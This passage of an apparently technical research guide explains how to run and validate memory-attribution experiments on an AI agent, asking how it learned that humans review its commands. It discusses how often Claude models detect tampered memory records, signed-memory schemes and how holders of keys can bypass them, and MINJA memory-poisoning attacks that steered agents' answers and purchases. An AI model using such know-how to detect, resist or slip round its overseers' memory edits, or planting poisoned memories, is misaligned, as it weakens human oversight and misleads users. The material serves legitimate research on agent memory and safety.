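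Since style is such a strong cue for Claude models, the experimenter should match each edited record to the agent's own writing. Having the same model do the rewriting is not enough, because Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text itself in the tests that gave the detection rates of 34%, 35% and 9%. When Wang and colleagues showed it five of its own normal replies before it wrote new insertions, detection fell to 6% for thinking tampering and to zero for the other two types. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, detection of thinking tampering fell from 89% to 4%.

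An experimenter who neutralises a record could do the same by showing the rewriting model several of the agent's real notes. This suits records that the agent wrote, such as R2, but in R1 the reviewer's words should resemble that reviewer's other messages. Wang and colleagues measured the fall with a question that allowed no reasoning, so an agent that reasons carefully about its records might catch more of the edits.

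Related information also has to match the record. If the experimenter changes the day in R3, a weekly summary might still mention Tuesday, or the file might show that somebody modified it an hour ago. Letta keeps its agents' memory files in git, which stores earlier versions of each file, so the experimenter has to remove the original text there too, as with Mem0's history table.

Some memory systems are designed to make undetected changes difficult. *MemLineage* (2026) describes entries that carry a creation time and a cryptographic signature from whoever wrote them. *MutMem* (2026) combines signatures with hashes (short codes computed from a record's content) to expose unauthorised changes. An experimenter who holds the signing keys can sign an altered record so that it passes the check. *MutMem* notes that a valid signature does not make a claim true. Without the keys, the experimenter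 would have to alter the text after the system checks it but before it reaches the model.

Keeping the records consistent after an edit means changing other records too. If the experimenter edits R3, two summaries and a file date, the result is the combined effect of all four edits. The experimenter should list every edit and make equivalent ones in the control condition.

The safest way to find out whether the agent noticed is to ask it after it has answered the probe question. Asking about tampering earlier would give the agent information about oversight, because it would learn that somebody may have edited its memory. Warnings also change behaviour. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 about possible insertions, its detection rate rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45. The rate at which it departed from genuine earlier replies also rose, from 1% to 12%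 in the past-round test.

Each copy of the maintenance agent should therefore answer one probe question, then one question about tampering, and not be used again. Copies with an unedited memory store should answer the same two questions in the same order, because a probe question about reviewers may itself make the agent suspicious. Nguyen and colleagues' results are a reason to try more than one wording of the tampering question, each on separate copies.

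### Subtracting the effect of a sham edit

The agent may notice even a careful edit in some runs. A sham edit, which leaves the record's information unchanged, helps to measure how much noticing matters. In an example with invented scores, the experimenter starts from a store without R1 and R2, where the agent scores 0.10 on whether people review its commands. The sham edit only rewords R7, while the real edit rewords R7 and also adds that an operator mentioned the repair.

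| Version of R7 | Score | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.10 | – |
| Sham edit | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Real edit | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The part of the rise that the new content explains is

$$0.25 - 0.15 = 0.10$$

Without the sham edit, the experimenter would have attributed the whole 0.25 to the remark about the operator, which is two and a half times the better estimate. The sham edit must go through the same process as the real one, with the same rewriting model, a similar length and the same changes to dates and files. Otherwise, subtracting its effect won't fully remove the effect of the editing process from the result.

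This control requires more runs. The earlier formula for comparing two proportions gives about 43 runs per version to distinguish 0.10 from 0.35, and about 329 to distinguish 0.25 from 0.35.

The subtraction also assumes that the agent notices both edits equally often. Suppose that noticing an edit raises the agent's score from 0.10 to 0.85. If the agent notices the sham edit in 20% of runs, noticing raises the average score by

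$$0.20 \times (0.85 - 0.10) = 0.15$$

This accounts for the entire effect of the sham edit. But the real edit adds a sentence, and the agent might notice it in 30% of runs:

$$0.30 \times (0.85 - 0.10) = 0.225$$

In that case, the content accounts for only 0.025 of the 0.25, instead of 0.10. The concern is realistic, because Opus 4.5 detected inserted text more often when the text argued against the model's preference. Comparing answers to the tampering question after sham and real edits should reveal a large difference. If there is one, a better sham edit would add a sentence of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the size of the disk.

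Resistance can instead make the estimate of 0.10 too low. An agent that distrusts the edited record may ignore the remark about the operator, but the same remark would have a larger effect in a record the agent trusted.

### Why dropping detected trials gives a biased result

Discarding every run in which the agent says that somebody edited its memory could bias the results. Whether the agent notices an edit probably depends on how closely it reads the record, which also affects what it learns from the content. Discarding these runs would be harmless if the agent noticed edits at random.

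Suppose an edited record contains strong evidence of monitoring. In 50 of 100 runs, the agent reads the record closely and scores 0.9. In the other 50, it skims the record and scores 0.1, the same as with a sham edit. Assume that noticing the edit does not change the answer. The average score is then 0.5, and the true effect is 0.5 minus the sham score of 0.1, or 0.4.

The agent notices the edit in 30 of the 50 runs in which it reads closely, and in none of the others. If the experimenter drops those 30 runs, 20 close readings and 50 skimmed ones remain:

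$$\frac{20 \times 0.9 + 50 \times 0.1}{70} \approx 0.33$$

The effect now appears to be 0.23, little more than half its true size. Dropping the detected runs from the sham condition as well doesn't help, because the score there is 0.1 no matter how closely the agent reads.

The bias can also make a record look more informative than it is. An agent may be more likely to suspect tampering in runs where it is more sceptical, and a genuine record would also have been less likely to convince it in those runs. Dropping them leaves the runs in which the agent more readily believes what it reads.

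Dropping runs would not remove every reaction to an edit either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.5 went against the inserted text in 12% to 28% of trials while answering that all the text was its own. Those trials would stay in the data, and the experimenter would have no way to identify them.

The experimenter should keep every run in the main result, including those in which the agent noticed an edit, and report how often it noticed each kind. If the agent often notices an edit, it is better to rewrite that edit and start again with fresh copies of the agent. The experimenter should choose the new wording using pilot runs with questions only about tampering, so that they can't pick, even by accident, the version that gives the most striking score on oversight.

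## Checking whether an attribution is right

An attribution experiment produces a list of records that seem to have taught the agent a fact. For a deployed agent, nobody can check that list against the truth, because nobody knows for certain how the agent learned the fact. But the experimenter can test the method on a memory store where they planted the fact themselves.

### Planting a fact with a known source

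The agent must have no way to guess the planted fact or look it up. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random strings in chat histories, such as a "private session token" of XQ7-VIOLET-3829. About 5.6 billion strings of this form are possible, so an agent that repeats one must have got it from memory. For the maintenance agent, the experimenter could plant a fact about its oversight that includes a random time, such as a record that somebody reads the command log every Friday at 03:47. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the agent is very unlikely to guess the right one.

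A matched copy of the agent, whose history is the same but lacks the planted fact, shows whether the fact has another source. *AfterDeleteBench* uses such pairs. In its main test, a single question recovered a deleted secret from the model Qwen2.5-7B in about two-thirds of cases, and never from the matched copies. If a matched copy of the maintenance agent mentioned 03:47, the time would have to be available elsewhere, perhaps in a server's schedule.

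The experimenter also has to confirm that the agent learned the planted fact. When the memory store held raw text, Chen and colleagues recovered 73% of their random strings from the model Gemma 3 12B. When it held only summaries of key facts, they recovered 29%, although the model's accuracy on questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. Summarising seems to lose random strings much more often than ordinary facts. If the agent's score stays at the baseline after a fact is planted, there is no knowledge to trace, so finding no source is not an error in the attribution method.

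The answer key should list where the fact entered the store and, separately, which records contain it at the time of the test, because deleting the original source may have no effect. In a deletion test on 50 histories, researchers recovered 21% of the strings from a store of key-fact summaries, whether or not they had deleted the original text the strings came from. Searching the store for "03:47" helps find the relevant records, but it can miss records that reveal the time only in combination. In *AfterDeleteBench*, three models rebuilt a secret in 62% to 99% of cases when it was stored as separate components with a public rule for joining them.

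### Running the test blind

An experimenter who knows which records are planted may unintentionally test them more thoroughly. A program should therefore choose the planted records at random and keep the list, while the experimenter receives only the store and the probe questions. Before starting, the experimenter should also set the rule for naming a record, such as a minimum effect on the score. Some stores should contain no planted fact, to show how often the method leads the experimenter to name a record when there is nothing to find.

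Here are invented results from 80 stores, 20 of each kind:

| What each store contains | Planted records | Planted records named | Other records named |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted record | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Two, either of which is enough | 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Two, both of which are needed | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| No planted record | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Recall is the share of planted records that the method names, and precision is the share of named records that were planted:

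$$\text{recall} = \frac{87}{100} = 0.87 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{87}{97} \approx 0.90$$

The method found only 30 of the 40 records that could substitute for each other, which is worse than its overall recall suggests. Removing one record at a time would probably do much worse on these records, as it did with redundant false memories in the tests of MeClear. The test also used only 20 stores of each kind, so finding 19 of 20 single records is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

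Results also depend on the kind of fact. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, facts that depended on a chain of relations between people or firms had the highest recovery rate after deletion in 12 of 16 configurations. Even before deletion, the memory systems answered 81% of questions about these facts, compared with 90% to 96% for other kinds. In R1, the agent has to infer from the evidence that people see its commands, so a test that plants only plainly stated facts would probably overstate how well the method works on evidence of that kind.

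### Finding harmful records that an attacker planted

The nearest published test is the evaluation of MemAudit, in which Tan and colleagues looked for harmful records without using labels that identified them. The harmful records came from MINJA, an attack that plants memories through ordinary conversation. In a question-answering test, the planted memories made the agent shift the letter of its answer whenever a question mentioned food. In a shopping test, they made it steer customers who wanted a toothbrush to one brand.

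The researchers removed the records that MemAudit ranked as most suspicious and ran the tasks again. They compared this with removing the same number of records by simpler rules. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Records removed | Question answering | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Chosen at random | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| Those retrieved most often | 67.0% | 69.2% |
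| Those that most contradict similar records | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| Those ranked highest by MemAudit | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Deleting random records did not help, so MemAudit succeeded because it chose the right ones. When it chose records by deletion effects alone, without searching for contradictions, 32.0% of the question-answering attacks and 48.3% of the shopping attacks still worked. We would expect this if some planted records could substitute for others.

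The method's success depends heavily on its settings and on how many records the attacker planted. In the question-answering test, giving the deletion effects 60% of the weight stopped every attack, but 34% of attacks succeeded with a weight of 40% and 29% with a weight of 80%. An experimenter should therefore adjust such a weight on different stores from those used for the final test. In the shopping test, the method stopped every attack when planted records made up 15% of the store, but 86.7% of attacks succeeded when they made up 24%. A known-answer test should therefore vary the number of planted copies. The paper gives two different figures for the model DeepSeek in the question-answering test with 20% of the store planted, 10% in one table and 0% in another.

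These results don't include precision or recall. A method that flagged every planted record along with many harmless ones could also stop every attack. That may be acceptable for someone repairing a compromised agent, but an experimenter who wants to know how the agent learned about its reviewers needs an accurate list of the records responsible.

### When deletion effects disagree with other signals

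Comparing deletion effects with another signal, such as how closely each record matches the question, takes less work than planting facts. *Counterfactual Ablation for Memory-Utility Evaluation* (2026), a preregistered case study, labelled each retrieved memory by how removing it alone affected whether the answer was correct. Across four large runs, rank correlations between the two signals ranged from −0.024 to 0.161, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The confidence interval for the run that the study treats as decisive includes zero.

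The study's abstract does not say which two quantities were correlated. They are probably the deletion labels and the similarity scores used for retrieval, since the abstract describes the labels as non-circular and distinguishes a memory's utility from its similarity. If so, the low correlations may simply mean that similarity is a poor guide to which memories matter, and they are not evidence that the deletion effects are wrong. In the flight-booking example from Pan and colleagues, the harmless decoy scored high on relevance, attention and perplexity (how poorly a model predicts the text), although it did not cause the leak.

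Noisy labels could also produce a low correlation. If the similarity scores are exact, the correlation that the experimenter observes is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of the deletion labels, the correlation between two independent sets of labels for the same memories. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the reliability 0.1, the observed correlation would be about 0.16, close to the highest value in the study. Averaging ten repeats of each deletion would raise the reliability to about 0.53 and the observed correlation to about 0.36. Experimenters should therefore check how well repeated measurements of deletion effects agree before comparing those effects with anything else. Testing only retrieved memories can lower the correlation further, because retrieval has already excluded the least similar ones.

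The study also trained a small model on the labels to rank memories. The model was 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary similarity search on four datasets, but only two of these gains were statistically significant. A standard keyword search beat the model by 13 to 22 points on three of the four datasets, and on a held-out sample the model could not distinguish useful memories from useless ones. These results are evidence against using the labels to train a ranking model this way, but the labels themselves still need to be tested on records whose effects are known.

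### Why a planted record was missed

If the method fails to name a planted record, the fault may lie in the agent's memory system instead. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe a way to separate these cases. Their benchmark, AgingBench, asks the same questions under three conditions. The agent first uses its memory normally, with accuracy $A_1$. Next, a perfect search supplies the relevant entries from the agent's own store, giving $A_2$. Finally, the agent receives the relevant passages from the original history, giving $A_3$. The differences point to the stage where the information was lost:

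$$\text{writing} = A_3 - A_2 \qquad \text{retrieval} = A_2 - A_1 \qquad \text{use} = 1 - A_3$$

Suppose the maintenance agent names the planted time in 40% of normal runs, 70% of runs with perfect search, and 95% of runs where it is given the original text. Writing errors account for failures in 25% of runs, retrieval errors for 30% and use errors for 5%, which add up to the 60% of normal runs that it got wrong. An attribution method that works on the memory store can't recover what the agent never wrote down. The researchers use these figures to identify the stage where errors likely arise, not to divide the causes exactly.

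Their main experiments ran for 50 sessions, with checkpoints from session 8, and some others ran for 200. Memory failed at different stages in different designs. With GPT-4o-mini, a system that kept rewriting a summary had lost 88% of the facts by session 50. One that stored raw passages had lost none, but its accuracy on unchanged facts still fell by 37 percentage points as similar entries crowded out the right ones. A planted record can therefore have a large effect in session 8 and almost none in session 50 without anyone editing it. The researchers found that direct questions overstate what agents can use in their work, so the known-answer test should include tasks.

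### Comparing the named records with the whole store

In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they can use what they saved in earlier sessions. They ran 26 families of tasks with saved state switched on and off, keeping the prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same. Saved state raised the average score by 0.13 to 0.24 across seven models. They call the comparison a "strong design control rather than a causal proof", partly because it does not show which saved item helped.

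For that reason they also checked whether the agent had written, read and updated the items that a task was meant to depend on. Two agent programs each gained 0.13, but one scored 0.64 on this check and the other 0.57. The same check can help test an attribution. If the method attributes a result to R5 but the logs show that R5 never reached the prompt, the attribution is probably an error or a side effect of the deletion. However, logs alone can't confirm that an attribution is right.

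Xue and colleagues included control tasks with irrelevant, outdated or missing records, and counted a gain as real only if it was larger than these controls could explain. For future work, they suggest deleting, replacing or corrupting individual items. That would extend their comparison of whole memory stores to the record-level experiments needed here.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Another check is to delete the named records, start the agent in a fresh session and see whether it learns the fact again as it works. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a saved record from a running agent changed nothing, because the content was still in its answer, summary, plan and cache.

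Suppose the experimenter removes R1 and R2, and the maintenance agent's score on whether people review its commands falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Twenty sessions later it is back at 0.7. The agent has regained three-quarters of what it lost:

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.75$$

The fall to 0.1 is still good evidence that the agent's knowledge depended on R1 and R2 when the experimenter removed them. The later rise means the agent had other ways to learn the fact, not that the attribution to R1 was wrong. Perhaps another reviewer quoted a command, or the agent found the software that logs its work. It may also have inferred the fact from traces of R1 in its other notes.

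Two more copies of the agent help to distinguish these explanations. One keeps all its records. The other has the same history, except that the reviewer never quoted the command, so R1 and R2 never existed. The scores below are invented.

| Copy of the agent | At the start | After 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 removed | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Never had R1 or R2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All records kept | 0.9 | 0.9 |

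The copy that never had R1 or R2 still gained 0.5, so most of the return probably came from new evidence. The remaining 0.1 may come from traces of the deleted records, if it is larger than chance variation. The agent first learned of its reviewers from R1, but it would probably have found out within 20 sessions anyway, so deleting records would be a poor way to keep it unaware of them. If the never-exposed copy had stayed at 0.1, the experimenter would need to look for surviving traces that the attribution missed.

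The copy with all its records shows what would have happened without the deletion. Given the losses in AgingBench, that copy's score might well have fallen to 0.6 as its memory filled up. Without this comparison, a score of 0.6 in the edited copy would look like a partial recovery, even though the agent had learned as much as it would have remembered with its records intact.

To find the new source, the experimenter can save the store after every session and ask fresh copies the probe questions. If the score jumps after session 12, the experimenter can look in the notes and tool output from that session. *AfterDeleteBench* continues the same saved state with and without permission to write, which suggests a further comparison. If the knowledge lasts into later sessions only when the agent can write, the agent is passing it on through new notes. If an agent that can't write still finds out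 partway through its tasks, it is learning the fact from its environment each time.

An agent can also recover deleted information so quickly that the deletion seems to have had no effect. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, deleting older content from a coding agent's prompt caused no significant fall in the number of tasks solved in 37 of 42 comparisons. But the agents often refetched the deleted content, and in 21 of the 42 comparisons they tended to need more steps, so their unchanged success did not show that they could do without it. The experimenter should therefore log what the agent reads as well as what it answers.

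A short test can miss slow relearning. In *Is this machine playing?*, each run after the memory edit lasted only an hour, and the agent might have rediscovered the erased technique in a longer run. If the score stays low, the experimenter should also check that the agent can still learn this kind of fact. Xie and colleagues do this by giving the agent a new value after a request to forget the old one.

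### What to report

Other researchers can judge an attribution only if they know how the experimenter obtained it. For the maintenance agent, a report would need at least these details:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 with an empty store and 0.9 with all ten records, using the same system prompt and tools |
| Level of intervention | R1 and R2 deleted from the store, with retrieval running normally |
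| Repeats | 105 runs per version, 21 for each of five wordings |
| Groups tested | Each record alone, and R1 with R2, but no other pairs |
| Sham edits | The score after a sham edit, and how often the agent noticed sham and real edits |
| Probe wording | The full text of every question and task, with the scoring rules |
| Model version | The exact versions of the agent's model, the model that writes its memory and any judge model |

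The list of which groups of records were tested together matters most when the experimenter finds no effect, because a record that seems irrelevant could substitute for another that nobody tested with it. The wording of the questions matters because effects measured on some questions may not carry over to others.

Checks on an attribution can easily leave out the model that writes the memory. When Zhu and colleagues replaced this model at session 30, one memory system's retention of stored facts was 64 percentage points lower than in a matched run without the change. Systems that store raw passages lost no facts.

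Averages also need a measure of spread. Xue and colleagues report a gain of 0.13 ± 0.04 for one agent program and 0.15 ± 0.06 for their improved version, and they do not treat the difference as a real overall improvement.

*MemSecBench* (2026), a test of attacks on agent memory, is a good example of what to save. It fixes the judge model, never switches to another model if one fails, and keeps each session's turns, tool events and memory snapshots. Another team could use these files to check whether an edit reached the prompt, without repeating the experiment. The report should also include the results of the known-answer test, with precision and recall for each kind of planted record, and the experimenter's rule for naming a record, as written down before seeing the key.
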